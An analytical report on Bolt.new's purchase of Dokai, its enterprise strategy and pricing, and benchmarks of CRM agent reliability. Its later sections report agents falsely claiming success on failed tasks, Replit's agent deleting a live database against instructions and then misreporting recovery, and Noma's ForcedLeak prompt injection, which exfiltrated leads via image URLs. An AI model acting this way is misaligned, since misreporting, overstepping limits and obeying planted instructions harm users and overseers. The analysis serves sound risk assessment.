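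OpenAI's article describes such an arrangement at Clay, which makes software for go-to-market teams. One of Clay's engineers set up a separate agent for each sales account. Every night, each agent reviews new material about its account, such as CRM records, emails, chat messages and calls, and updates a folder on the deal. In the morning, a coordinating agent turns the updates into a short list of tasks, such as replying to a customer's unanswered question. Clay says this saves the engineer about an hour of sorting through messages each night.

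This is the closest public parallel to Dokai's product, although it comes from a company with an interest in selling agents and describes only one person's saving. The seller at Clay still looks at the evidence and decides what to do. Dokai's agents seem to have gone further, since they also changed CRM records. One engineer built the Clay system, which suggests that the basic arrangement isn't hard to build. Making it work in many customers' CRMs, each with its own fields and conventions, is presumably harder.

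Using several agents has drawbacks. Each needs its own instructions and background, which uses tokens, and the coordinating agent may receive only summaries, so a mistake in a summary is easy to miss. Agents can also make conflicting changes. For instance, if one is researching a company and another its subsidiary, both might try to correct the same record, and the orchestration layer then has to decide which change to accept. A second agent can check the first one's work, but this helps less if both run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

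### How small errors add up

The payroll example can show how much difference the checks make. The numbers here are only illustrative, and none of them comes from Dokai.

If the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. An account is right only if every step is, so about 163 of the 200 accounts would be right and 37 would be wrong.

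Suppose a check at the end of each account catches 80 percent of the faulty ones, and the agent retries each of those once from the beginning. The check catches about 29 of the 37 faulty accounts and misses 7. The agent gets 24 of the 29 right on the second try, which brings the total correct to 187. A second check of the remaining 5 flags about 4 for a person to review and misses 1. About 8 accounts are therefore wrong without anyone knowing.

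The check can be improved in two ways, and they have quite different effects.

| Arrangement | Right | Passed to a person | Wrong without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 163 | 0 | 37 |
| Check after each account catches 80% | 187 | 4 | 8 |
| Check after each account catches 95% | 192 | 6 | 2 |
| Check after each step catches 80% | 192 | 1 | 8 |

(Each check allows one retry, and some rows don't add up to exactly 200 because of rounding.)

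When each step is checked, the agent redoes only one step instead of ten, so the retry nearly always works and a person has less to do. But the check still misses a fifth of the errors, so the number of hidden mistakes stays at 8. Only a check that catches more errors would lower that number. More retries wouldn't help, because the agent never retries an unnoticed mistake.

The calculation assumes that the check raises no false alarms and that errors are independent, but real errors often have a common cause. If two businesses share a name and the agent picks the wrong one, it may well pick the wrong one again on the second try. If somebody renames a field in the CRM, the same step can fail for all 200 accounts.

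The 98 percent is also a guess. In Salesforce's pilot, Gemini finished 88 percent of the longer tasks, which averaged 27 steps, so its success rate was about 99.5 percent per step. At that rate, about 190 of the 200 accounts would be right even without a check. But the agent had a recording to follow in those tasks, which it wouldn't have when researching an unfamiliar business.

The eight hidden errors are also hard to find afterwards, because they are among about 195 accounts that all look finished. A sales manager who spot-checks 20 of those accounts has roughly a 60 percent chance of finding at least one error.

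## Why does Bolt.new want large companies as customers?

Bolt.new had millions of users and could have concentrated on people building websites at the weekend. A company that lets agents into its CRM will ask harder questions than they do. Bolt.new's CEO, Eric Simons, explained why it turned to businesses in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, an interview with Asplund for the research firm Sacra.

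The interview is undated but almost certainly comes from early 2026. Asplund asks about the past week's excitement over OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, says interest in it peaked in March 2026. Asplund's introduction also gives Figma's revenue for all of 2025. Simons therefore means 2025 when he says "last year".

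### Customers who leave and customers who stay

According to Simons, Bolt.new spent the first half of 2025 testing whether it could compete with Wix, which sells website-building tools to individuals and small businesses. Plenty of people signed up, but too many soon left. Product managers and developers at companies kept paying about as reliably as business customers usually do. In the third quarter, Bolt.new went back to selling to companies, as StackBlitz had done before.

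Suppose 420 people each pay $20 a month, which was roughly the average for Bolt.new's customers in early 2025, according to Asplund, in *Bolt.new at $40M ARR*. Together they bring in about $100,000 a year. If 10 percent of them leave every month, Bolt.new has to find 42 new customers a month just to stand still, and only about 120 of the original 420 are left after a year. A company that signs an annual contract for $100,000 owes the whole sum even if its employees lose interest in March. (The 10 percent is only an illustration, because Bolt.new has not published its rate.)

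A former marketing executive at the company also told Asplund, in *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*, that many early users tried the product and never came back. Some had no project in mind. Others ran out of tokens partway through a build and had no easy way to continue, a pricing fault that could have driven away business users too. Bolt.new has since let paying customers carry unused tokens into the next month, so some of the early losses may have been avoidable. The executive left soon after the launch, however, so this account does not cover the experiments of 2025.

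The executive also recalls that StackBlitz built Bolt.new with large companies in mind. It hoped they would run an open-source AI code editor on their own machines and pay for WebContainers to do so. The founders gave little thought to making money from the editor itself and charged $9 a month, the same as for their older product. The move into enterprise sales was in part a return to that plan.

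According to Asplund's summary of the Simons interview, consumers could switch to a competitor at almost no cost. In the transcript, Simons says this about throwaway prototypes, which employees of large companies also build. A product manager can make one mock-up in Bolt.new and the next in Figma Make. Business customers are less likely to switch once Bolt.new works with their own components and systems and its code goes into their real products. Dokai's technology should help keep them if it connects Bolt.new's applications to their CRMs.

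Simons had little time to see how long companies stay. A 12-month contract signed in July 2025, at the start of the new sales effort, would not come up for renewal until July 2026, several months after the interview. The good retention he described must have come mostly from monthly subscriptions or from StackBlitz's older business. He was worried about renewals, and recalled that companies bought almost any software on offer in 2021, then a year later cut whatever they weren't using.

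One named customer, the media technology company Digital Virgo, did expand, from 50 seats to nearly 70 within a year, according to Bolt.new's announcement of its partnership with Microsoft. Its chief technology officer, Julien Menard, used Bolt.new to build a video streaming app that launched in three to four months instead of 12, with one main developer instead of a team of four or five. Bolt.new chose the example, and the 12 months is presumably an estimate, since nobody built the same app without Bolt.new for comparison. Menard is also an expert, so his result doesn't show what a sales manager who cannot program would achieve.

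### Revenue, profit and the share from business

StackBlitz's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was stuck at $0.7 million and the company was weeks from closing when it launched Bolt.new on 3 October 2024, according to Poyar's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*. Sacra estimates that ARR reached $4 million within four weeks and $20 million after about two months. Growth then slowed. The next $20 million took three or four months, depending on whether ARR passed $40 million in February 2025, according to Asplund, or in March, according to Sacra's company profile.

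At $20 a month each, an ARR of $40 million would mean about 170,000 paying customers. The notes to the Bolt.new talk at the AI Engineer conference list more than a million monthly users in March 2025, so at most roughly one in six active users was paying. The $40 million figure was more than a year and a half old when Bolt.new bought Dokai, and no newer figure is public.

Simons gave Asplund two figures for the share of revenue that comes from business. Early in the interview he said that product managers, developers and companies were "getting close to at least half of our revenue this year". Later he put business revenue at about 25 percent "today". The first figure may be a forecast for the whole of 2026, or it may include professionals who pay for their own subscriptions. In the summary, Asplund instead applies the 25 percent to enterprise customers alone and expects all business customers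 together to pass half during the year.

Whichever reading is right, the share of revenue from businesses is a poor measure of progress on its own. It would rise from 25 to 50 percent if business revenue tripled while consumer revenue stayed level, but also if business revenue didn't grow and consumer revenue fell by two-thirds. Simons expected most of the growth to come from business. Bolt.new has not announced whether the share passed 50 percent.

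Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running a service, which for Bolt.new are mainly language models. Sacra put Bolt.new's gross margin at roughly 40 percent in May 2025. Simons says it is "nearly 70%" in the interview transcript, while Asplund's summary gives the same answer as "around 70% plus". By either figure, direct costs had fallen from about 60 cents per dollar of revenue to about 30 in less than a year.

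Simons gives much of the credit to WebContainers, which spare Bolt.new the cost of renting a computer for each open project. WebContainers can explain why its margin is higher than a competitor's, but not why it rose, because Bolt.new already used them in May 2025. Simons also mentions caching, which avoids paying for a model to process the same text repeatedly, and open-source models that Bolt.new trains further on its own data. A price increase may also have helped. Sacra's profile lists 10 million tokens a month at $20 in one place and $25 in another. If the higher price came after May 2025 and costs stayed the same, that alone would raise a 40 percent margin to 52 percent.

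The two margins may also measure different things. A company can count the tokens it gives free users as a cost of running the service or as marketing, and counting them as marketing makes the gross margin higher. Neither Sacra nor Simons says which method they used.

Simons also said that Bolt.new was profitable but, according to the transcript, added that this "will shortly change as we reinvest aggressively". Asplund's summary omits this qualification. Serving large companies is one likely use for the money. Simons said they were often confused about how to adopt AI tools, and that some AI laboratories were hiring engineers to help customers get started. Sales staff and setup help can cost a lot without lowering the gross margin, depending on how a company keeps its accounts, so Bolt.new could keep a gross margin of 70 percent and still lose money on its new customers for some time.

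### What 200 users would cost

A large company can buy the same Teams plan as a small team. Bolt.new's *Pricing* lists it at $30 per member a month, with at least 10 million tokens for each member. For 200 people, that comes to $72,000 a year before tax. Enterprise customers instead sign a custom annual contract and pay for the tokens they use.

Bolt.new does not publish a standard Enterprise price, but its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, offers a 12-month "Enterprise Custom" contract for $100,000. It lists seats at $150 and tokens at $0.01 as additional usage. The listing does not state how many seats the base price includes or whether the $150 covers a month or a year, and both details heavily affect the cost for 200 people.

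| Way of buying | Cost for 200 people in a year |
|---|---|
| Teams plan | $72,000 |
| AWS contract, if the base price includes all 200 seats | $100,000 |
| AWS contract, if each seat adds $150 a year | $130,000 |
| AWS contract, if each seat adds $150 a month | $460,000 |

(The Teams figure includes the basic token allowance. The AWS figures leave out any extra tokens.)

Sacra's profile gives the AWS token price as one cent per token, but at that rate a single Teams member's monthly allowance would cost $100,000. Individual subscribers pay $20 per 10 million extra tokens, according to No Code MBA's *Bolt Pricing 2026* (2026), a guide that earns commission on some of its links. At that price one cent buys 5,000 tokens, so the "token" on AWS is probably a billing unit worth one cent. Giving 200 people the Teams plan's allowance would add $48,000 a year at the $20 rate, though Enterprise customers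 may well negotiate a lower one.

The Teams plan looks cheaper for most companies with 200 users, but No Code MBA points out that members cannot pool their token allowances. If 20 people build every day and the other 180 log in once a month, the 20 may run out while most of the company's tokens go unused. Paying by consumption suits that pattern better.

Enterprise customers also get controls that some companies need. According to Bolt.new, only the Enterprise plan includes dedicated infrastructure, rules for how long the service keeps data, and audit logs, which record who did what. A bank that has to show its regulator who published an application could not use the Teams plan, whatever its price. Bolt.new's comparison table lists single sign-on, which lets employees log in with their company account, under both plans.

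One contract at the AWS base price earns Bolt.new the same revenue as 333 individual subscribers on the $25 Pro plan. Adding $20 million of ARR would take 200 such contracts or about 67,000 Pro subscribers. Actual contract prices may differ considerably from the listed price, since Bolt.new asks AWS customers to get in touch for a custom plan. Business customers also don't necessarily bring in that much revenue. Digital Virgo's 70 seats, for example, would cost only about $25,000 a year on the Teams plan.

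### Buying through a marketplace

When a large company takes on a new software supplier, its staff usually have to agree a contract, add the supplier to the accounts system and arrange payment, which can take longer than deciding to buy. Companies that already rent computing from Amazon can buy Bolt.new on AWS Marketplace and pay through their existing AWS bill. More than 99 percent of AWS's 1,000 largest customers had at least one marketplace subscription in late 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode*.

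Microsoft Marketplace does the same for companies with Microsoft agreements. Bolt.new announced its partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, according to Sacra, and its product is now on sale there. Anthropic's customers can also spend money they have already committed to Anthropic on Bolt.new. A manager who wants to try Bolt.new may therefore not need a new budget, which could matter more than the price.

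A marketplace makes it easier to pay, but the customer's own security staff still have to decide whether Bolt.new is safe enough to handle company code and data. AWS states that it does not guarantee what sellers write about their products. Bolt.new's AWS listing also had no customer reviews to help a cautious buyer, though that may mean little, since companies can buy there without leaving one.

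The two listings make different offers. On AWS, Bolt.new promises that both technical and non-technical employees can build complete applications and run them on Bolt.new's hosting. On Microsoft's marketplace, it addresses "engineering-led organizations" and mainly offers front-end code, the part of an application that users see, which the customer's engineers then connect to their own systems on Azure. The Microsoft offer fits what Simons told Asplund, that large companies often have their own infrastructure and don't need Bolt.new's. It also leaves the engineers in charge, who can often block a purchase.

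Sacra's profile describes a risk in selling through Microsoft. Microsoft owns the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and could build more app generation into its own products. Bolt.new would then depend on a competitor to reach some of its biggest customers.

### Competitors that sell to everyone

Lovable's success is the main evidence against Simons's strategy. Lovable sells to everyone from individuals to large companies, and in September 2026 it passed $600 million in annualised revenue. That is 15 times Bolt.new's last public figure, which is a year and a half older, so the real gap may be smaller. Lovable also says that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use its product. If so, a company can win individuals and large businesses at the same time.

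Emergent, an Indian company that launched a consumer app builder in mid-2025, has also grown fast. Sacra's *Emergent* estimates that the company's ARR rose from $25 million in December 2025 to $100 million in February 2026, with about 150,000 paying customers. That is about $56 a month per customer, nearly three times what Bolt.new's average customer paid a year earlier.

A company can lose customers quickly and still grow if it finds new ones faster, so fast growth doesn't prove Simons wrong about customers leaving. Three-quarters of Emergent's ARR in February was no more than two months old, too new for anyone to know how much of it would last. Lovable's revenue is stronger evidence against him, because if its customers left as fast as Simons says Bolt.new's did, it would need an enormous number of new ones to stay at $600 million.

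Money may partly explain why Bolt.new and Lovable chose different customers. Sacra calls Lovable the best-funded specialist in the field, with $330 million raised at a valuation of $6.6 billion, against about $135 million raised by StackBlitz. Simons told Asplund that competitors were raising very large sums to pursue consumers, and that Wix was spending heavily on advertising for Base44, the app builder it bought in June 2025. Wix can also offer Base44 to its roughly 300 million users. Bolt.new could hardly outspend such competitors, so focusing on businesses may have made sense for it even if a broad audience suits Lovable.

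Business customers have plenty of other choices, though. Many product teams already use Figma's design software, and every Figma licence includes its app builder, Figma Make. Figma's revenue grew 40 percent to $1.05 billion in 2025. Simons argues that Figma Make produces mock-ups that engineers cannot use, whereas Bolt.new's code can go into the real product. He has an interest in saying so, and a company that only wants mock-ups has little reason to pay for a second tool. Replit, another app builder, has an enterprise plan with security and identity controls. Simons said Bolt.new's sales staff heard a little about Replit and nothing about Lovable.

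Anthropic may be the most awkward competitor, because Bolt.new also depends on its models. Since October 2025, large companies have been able to buy Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through AWS Marketplace with premium seats of Claude for Enterprise (AWS Marketplace Blog, *Claude for Enterprise Premium Seats with Claude Code Now Available*, 2025). AWS gave the price of an ordinary seat as $40 a month with a minimum of 25 seats, or $96,000 a year for 200 people. That is close to Bolt.new's base price on the same marketplace, and a company may not want to pay for both.

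Simons named Claude Code and Cursor, an AI code editor, as two of the few products that fit well into a company's existing software. He uses Claude Code himself for detailed programming. He says Bolt.new's advantage is that a product manager can use it without typing commands, and that its agent already has the company's design system. But model makers can improve their interfaces too. The former marketing executive expected small companies to lose their lead once a larger one seriously entered the market, because the larger one already has the customers.

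Bolt.new still wants individuals and smaller businesses as customers too. In September 2026 it introduced Bolt Lite, a $9 plan that runs only on its cheaper Forge agent, according to Bolt.new's *Release notes*. It also pays users up to $50 for each friend who subscribes. In November, its homepage still had sections for entrepreneurs, small businesses and agencies as well as enterprises.

This makes sense if individuals lead Bolt.new to companies. Simons said that people often try the product in their free time and then take it to work, so a customer who pays $25 a month, or nothing, may be worth more than the subscription. Individuals can also help cut costs. Since 7 October 2026, a setting has allowed Bolt.new to train AI models on a user's projects and chats. It is on by default outside the EU, the UK and Switzerland. Better models of its own would make Bolt.new less dependent on Anthropic.

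### Three claims about adoption

Bolt.new says that 75 percent of the Fortune 500, or 375 companies, use its product. It doesn't say whether they pay, how many of their employees use it, or how recently. If a single sign-up with a work email address counts, a company could be included without its management having chosen Bolt.new. For example, if one employee in 10,000 has tried it, a company with 20,000 employees would have an 86 percent chance of having at least one user.

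Lovable's claim has the same weakness. If 75 percent of the Fortune 500 use Bolt.new and two-thirds use Lovable, at least 208 companies must use both. Yet Simons said that Lovable never came up in Bolt.new's sales conversations. He said this in an interview some months before both claims, so Lovable may have caught up since. The simpler explanation is that many of these users are individual employees trying the tools, possibly without the knowledge of the people who sign contracts.

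The other two claims come from the announcement of the Dokai deal. According to Lagonsin, Bolt.new says that about half of its enterprise customers start building applications before they sign a contract. This supports Simons's account of people bringing the product to work, but it covers only companies that eventually signed. If 100 companies signed and 50 of them had built something first, the share of trials that led to a sale would be 83% if 60 companies had tried building, but only 1% if 5,000 had. Bolt.new has published neither the number of trials nor the number of enterprise customers.

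Bolt.new also says that the average customer deploys a first application within 34 days. The count could start when the company signs or when an employee first logs in. For the half of customers that build before signing, these dates may be months apart. "Deploy" could also mean publishing a test page on Bolt.new's own hosting, which anyone can do in minutes, or releasing an application that handles real customer data, which may need weeks of review by engineers and security staff.

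Individual customers' times can also differ greatly from the average. If nine customers deploy after 10 days and a tenth takes 250, the average is 34 days. A customer that never deploys an application has no deployment time to count, so Bolt.new's average may leave out its least successful customers.

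## How reliable and safe are agents that work in business systems without a person?

Bolt.new says it bought Dokai because large customers want agents that do their work every day in the systems they already run. Working every day requires high reliability. Suppose an agent updates a CRM each working day and gets the whole job right 99 percent of the time. Over a year of 250 working days, it will fail on two or three days on average, and its chance of having no failures is 8 percent. At 99.9 percent, that chance rises to 78 percent.

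Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes. For business work, they usually build a copy of a company's software, fill it with invented records, give the agent a task and check what it did. None of the benchmarks below includes Dokai's agents, so the results show only what agents built on widely available models can do.

### Finding answers in a CRM

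In May 2025, Salesforce published *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), one of the first broad tests of AI agents on sales work. The researchers set up two CRMs with invented data, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers, each with tens of thousands of records. For each CRM, they wrote 100 questions on each of 19 kinds of task, such as sending a support case to the right queue, finding an impossible product combination in a quote, or deciding whether a prospect met the company's written criteria. The agents could search the records but not change them. Software compared each answer with the correct one.

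The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58 percent in the consumer CRM when the request contained everything it needed. When it had to get missing details from a simulated user, its best score in either CRM was 35 percent. The researchers read 20 of its failed conversations, and in 9 the agent had not asked for all the information the task required.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 percent in one CRM and 90 percent in the other when following a set workflow, but only 41 and 42 percent when checking records against company policy. Account tiering, which determines whom a salesperson calls, is closer to the policy tasks because the agent has to apply written criteria to a mixture of facts. An agent of that time would probably have struggled most with this part of Dokai's job.

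### Changing the records

Dokai's agents wrote to the CRM, where a mistake can do more harm than a wrong answer that somebody reads and discards. Newer benchmarks test agents on this kind of work. On 2 December 2026 Salesforce released a set of 555 tasks in which agents change records while talking to a simulated user. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) passes an attempt only if it meets every condition of the task. The conditions can cover the agent's actions and their order, the final state of the records, the reply to the user, and the records the agent must leave alone.

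Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the 16 models, with 83.6 percent, and cost about 3 cents a task. Claude Opus 5 came second and cost about 34 cents a task. The models did worst in customer support, averaging 56 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18 sales tasks, but a model that succeeds 85 percent of the time would do that about once in 20 tries, and with 16 models in the test, one of them could easily have been lucky. A smaller Salesforce test has 97 tasks for agents in five jobs, including sales development representative, the employee who finds and qualifies prospects. The best models passed 91 percent of the tasks, according to *Salesforce Koa* (2026).

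AutomationBench tests something closer to work without a person. Its maker, Zapier, sells software that connects business applications. The agent gets a single message, cannot ask questions, and has to find its way around 47 simulated programs (Shepard and Salimans, 2026, *AutomationBench*). It is scored only on the data it leaves behind at the end.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes a sample sales task. A manager announces that the company has closed the Meridian Corp deal and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. The CRM contains three deals with nearly identical names. The spreadsheets list an old exchange rate and an old account tier above the current ones, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. The customer's parent company has an urgent support case open, so another team needs to know too. An agent that uses the old tier sends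 the notice to the wrong vice-president and fails, even if it gets everything else right.

When Zapier launched the benchmark in April 2026, the best model completed 9.9 percent of the tasks. By November, the best overall score was 56.3 percent, and the best score in sales was 59 percent, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Scores have risen very quickly, but an agent that fails about four in ten sales tasks is still far from being able to work alone.

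The gap between 59 percent here and a perfect score on Salesforce's sales tasks exists largely because Shepard and Salimans deliberately made their tasks harder with irrelevant data, similar names and overriding rules. When they tried simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Haiku 4.5, a small model, completed 97 percent of them. How well an agent does in a real company therefore depends heavily on the state of the company's records. A CRM that several sales teams have filled in over ten years probably has some of the same problems.

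Strict scoring also doesn't show how much of a failed task the agent finished. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent run of the same benchmark, gives credit for each objective within a task. Gemini 4 Neon completed 94 percent of the objectives, or 79 percent counting only those it completed without breaking a rule. In July 2026, the best score on the second measure was 48.6 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A sales team can use a record with five correct fields out of six if somebody knows which field is wrong.

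Model rankings change with the kind of work, so a company cannot simply pick the top-ranked model. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, another test of office tasks, GPT-5.5 was third overall and the best at customer service but 20th of 28 on tasks in the workplace program Teams, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Bolt.new chooses the models behind its agents for its customers. If it does the same for sales agents, it will have to repeat such tests whenever it switches models.

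### Why one success is not enough

Most benchmark scores count one attempt at each task. But a sales team that gives an agent the same job every Monday needs it to succeed each time. Some researchers therefore run each task several times and count only the tasks the agent never fails.

Tau-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations with an airline and an online shop, already used this stricter count. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses tau-bench, because errors can build up over its long conversations and its explicit rules on refunds and fees make violations measurable.

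In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and four universities, went further and ran each of 507 tasks 20 times. The tasks included refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for access to internal software. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a payment company's benchmark of 50 long tasks based on the company's own procedures, produced similar results over three attempts.

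| Benchmark and model | Attempts per task | Average success | Tasks that never failed | Expected if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 85.5% | 78.2% | 62.6% |
| BizAgentBench, GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
| Thinkingbox, Kimi K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.1% |

(Thinkingbox is the name of Li and colleagues' benchmark. The last column assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and raises the average success rate to the power of the number of attempts.)

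The models did far better than the figures in the last column because some tasks are harder than others. Claude Opus 5 got nearly half of the tasks right all 20 times, so its failures were concentrated in the other half. This is better for a business than the average suggests, because a company can run each task many times before launch, let the agent handle those it gets right every time, and keep a person on the rest.

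The single-attempt score can also make two models look more alike than they are. Kimi K3 was only nine points behind Claude Opus 5 on average, but it was fully reliable on little more than a third as many tasks. The company could therefore safely hand over much less work to Kimi K3.

Twenty successes in a row don't show that an agent is reliable, because one that fails one time in ten still has a 12 percent chance of passing 20 trials. To be 95 percent confident that an agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, a company would need about 300 trials without a failure. Few companies are likely to run that many for every task, and they would have to start again whenever they changed the model or renamed a CRM field.

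### Results outside simulations

Evidence from real sales teams is scarce, apart from what vendors say about their own products. The trial in Brazil by Schulz and colleagues used a real laboratory's website, but its agent only had to copy documents, not judge them.

At the other extreme, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers whole freelance projects. Human evaluators decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark first appeared, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later met it on 15.8 percent. This method is closer to how a customer judges work than checking database fields is, but a finished freelance project is also far more complicated than a CRM record.

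Dokai's tasks fall between the two. Looking up a headcount is similar to fetching a report, while sorting accounts into tiers takes some of the judgement that a freelance client pays for. Neither Bolt.new nor Dokai has published a fair trial of the agents. Such a trial would give half of a sales team's accounts to agents and half to people, then have someone who didn't know who had handled each account check the records.

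### Wrong entries that spread

Agents often report that they have finished a task when they haven't. When AutomationBench launched, Anthropic's Opus model reported success on 72 percent of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 on 84 percent, and Gemini on 91 percent. Shepard and Salimans found that agents given a list of 12 emails or 8 sales leads often handled only some of them, then wrote a summary as if they had handled them all.

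In the Salesforce tests of December 2026, about a tenth of the attempts in which the reply mattered produced an acceptable reply but failed another check. In one example, an agent put the same $15.50 purchase through twice. It had taken the right steps in the right order and told the customer the right things, so the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which stood at 310 instead of 155.

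How often agents make wrong updates depends a lot on the model. Li and colleagues classified each failed attempt by its main fault. For Claude Opus 5, a wrong update was the main fault in 2 percent of failures, or about one in 150 of all attempts. For o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, it was the main fault in more than one in five of all attempts. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers attributed most failures to trouble with tools, a category that includes cases where the agent carried on as if a failed step had worked.

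Once a CRM contains a wrong entry, other people and programs treat it as fact. If an agent records the payroll company's 3,000-employee manufacturer as having 30 employees, the manufacturer goes into the bottom tier. The marketing software then sends it the newsletter for small firms, and the sales forecast leaves it out. Next month a second agent may look for similar companies and use the manufacturer as an example of a small customer. Any of these errors can remain after someone corrects the headcount.

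### Too much access

An agent can do more damage if it has access to things it does not need. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, despite instructions not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

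Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Separate databases are the stronger protection, because telling the agent to stop had not worked for Lemkin.

A low number of violations doesn't always mean that an agent is safe. In Salesforce's tests, 165 of the 555 tasks included something the agent must not do, such as changing another customer's record. The models stayed within these limits in 91 percent of attempts but completed the whole task in only 67 percent, so in some attempts they may have done too little to break a rule. On AutomationBench-AA, the models with the fewest violations include Gemma 3 12B, a small 2025 model that probably didn't finish much of the work.

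### Hostile instructions and leaked data

A language model reads both its instructions and its data as text, so anyone who can show an agent text can try to give it orders. This technique is called prompt injection. Dokai's agents researched prospects, so they presumably read pages written by strangers.

Noma Security, a company that tests AI systems, demonstrated such an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and published it in September 2025 under the name ForcedLeak. Noma's researchers hid instructions in the description field of a web form, of the kind many companies use to turn visitors' enquiries into sales leads in the CRM. When an employee asked the agent about the new lead, the agent also followed the hidden instructions, collecting details of other leads and sending them out in the web address of an image.

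Salesforce restricted where such images could come from, but its list of approved addresses included one that had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. Salesforce took back the address and, on 8 September 2025, began blocking its agents from sending data to any address not on a trusted list. The hidden instructions could still reach the model after this change, but there was no obvious way to send the data out.

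Telling an agent to ignore instructions in its data is hard because some of them are legitimate. In the Meridian task, the agent has to find the rule for notifying teams in an email and obey it. Shepard and Salimans noticed that this resembles an attack, so their tasks tell the agent which policy documents to consult. A company can likewise keep its rules in one place that outsiders cannot write to.

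An agent can also give away data just because somebody asks for it. Huang and colleagues had simulated users request other customers' phone numbers, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing rules. With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3 percent of these requests. When the researchers told the models to protect confidential data, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24 percent, but its score on two legitimate customer tasks fell from 39 to 33 percent. Newer models may well refuse more often. The surest protection is still to give an agent that talks to a customer no access to other customers' records.

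### What the safeguards cost

Most of these failures have a known remedy, though it usually slows down part of the work. The slowdowns listed below are rough judgements for an agent that maintains sales records.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Deletions and edits outside the job | Time to set up, and a halt when the job needs something new |
| Approval of irreversible steps | Wrong emails, deletions and payments | A wait for a person, often until the next morning |
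| Reversible writes, which keep the old value | Wrong entries | Almost none until somebody has to restore the data |
| Logs | Errors that nobody noticed at the time | Almost none for the agent, but hours for the person who reads them |
| A test copy of the CRM | Faults in a new or changed agent | Days before launch and after each big change |
| A separate agent for reading websites | Hostile instructions and leaks | An extra handover for each account |

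Narrow permissions may also help an agent complete more tasks. On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6 percent of tasks when it had to search through about 500 possible actions, and 14.3 percent when it had only the Zapier tools that each task needed. Part of the gain came from Zapier's simpler tools, which raised the score to 12.8 percent even without the restriction. Restricting tools this way also requires someone to know in advance what a task needs, which is easy for filling in headcounts but harder when an agent plans its own work.

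Approval takes more staff time than any other safeguard. If a sales manager spends 30 seconds on each of the payroll company's 200 accounts, the review takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the manager's attention will probably fade well before the end. Reviewing only the 20 accounts in the top tier takes 10 minutes but misses the manufacturer that the agent wrongly put at the bottom. A sensible compromise is to review the top tier, any account that moved more than one tier, and a random sample of the rest.

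BizAgentBench counts an approval only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, covers the exact operation, and arrives before the agent acts. A manager who tells an agent to "clean up the duplicates" has not approved the deletion of 40 particular records, so the agent should show the manager the list before deleting them.

Correcting an agent's mistake afterwards does not always undo it. Zhao and colleagues describe an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays a $60 bill, and a later refund restores the balance. The final balance is acceptable, but the account fell to $0 in between, which broke the company's rule. An agent that emails a price list to the wrong customer also cannot fix the mistake by deleting its own copy.

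But waiting can also make a task fail. In another of the payment company's tasks, the deadline to book a priority delivery passes before the warehouse has confirmed the goods, so an agent that waits for confirmation misses it. A company that requires approvals therefore needs someone available to give them, or a rule for what the agent may do if nobody answers.

Dokai's choice of tasks looks sensible because research, tiering, data enrichment and record updates are all reversible if the CRM keeps the old values, and none of them requires the agent to contact a customer. Sales teams could reasonably let an agent do this work overnight and check a sample in the morning. Sending emails, changing prices or merging customer records would be riskier. If Bolt.new extends Dokai's agents to such work, it will need approvals that Dokai may not have needed.

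### OpenClaw 2.0

Such controls are quickly becoming standard. The open-source agent OpenClaw, for example, began as a personal assistant that people ran on their own computers and messaged through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Version 2.0, which its developers announced at the end of August 2026, is meant for teams and adds many of the safeguards a company would ask for.

It has role-based permissions, approval controls, an activity log, and better protection for passwords and keys. It also has stronger sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off environment where it can reach only certain files and programs. A user with limited access can request administrator rights, but an administrator has to approve the request. According to Franzen, the owner of a session can decide whether a colleague may read it, suggest changes or take part, and the software can record who sent each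 instruction.

If an agent moves 50 accounts into the wrong tier, a sales manager could use that record to find out whether the agent misread the rules or somebody gave it a bad instruction. The interface also pairs each action with its result, so a reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's own summary.

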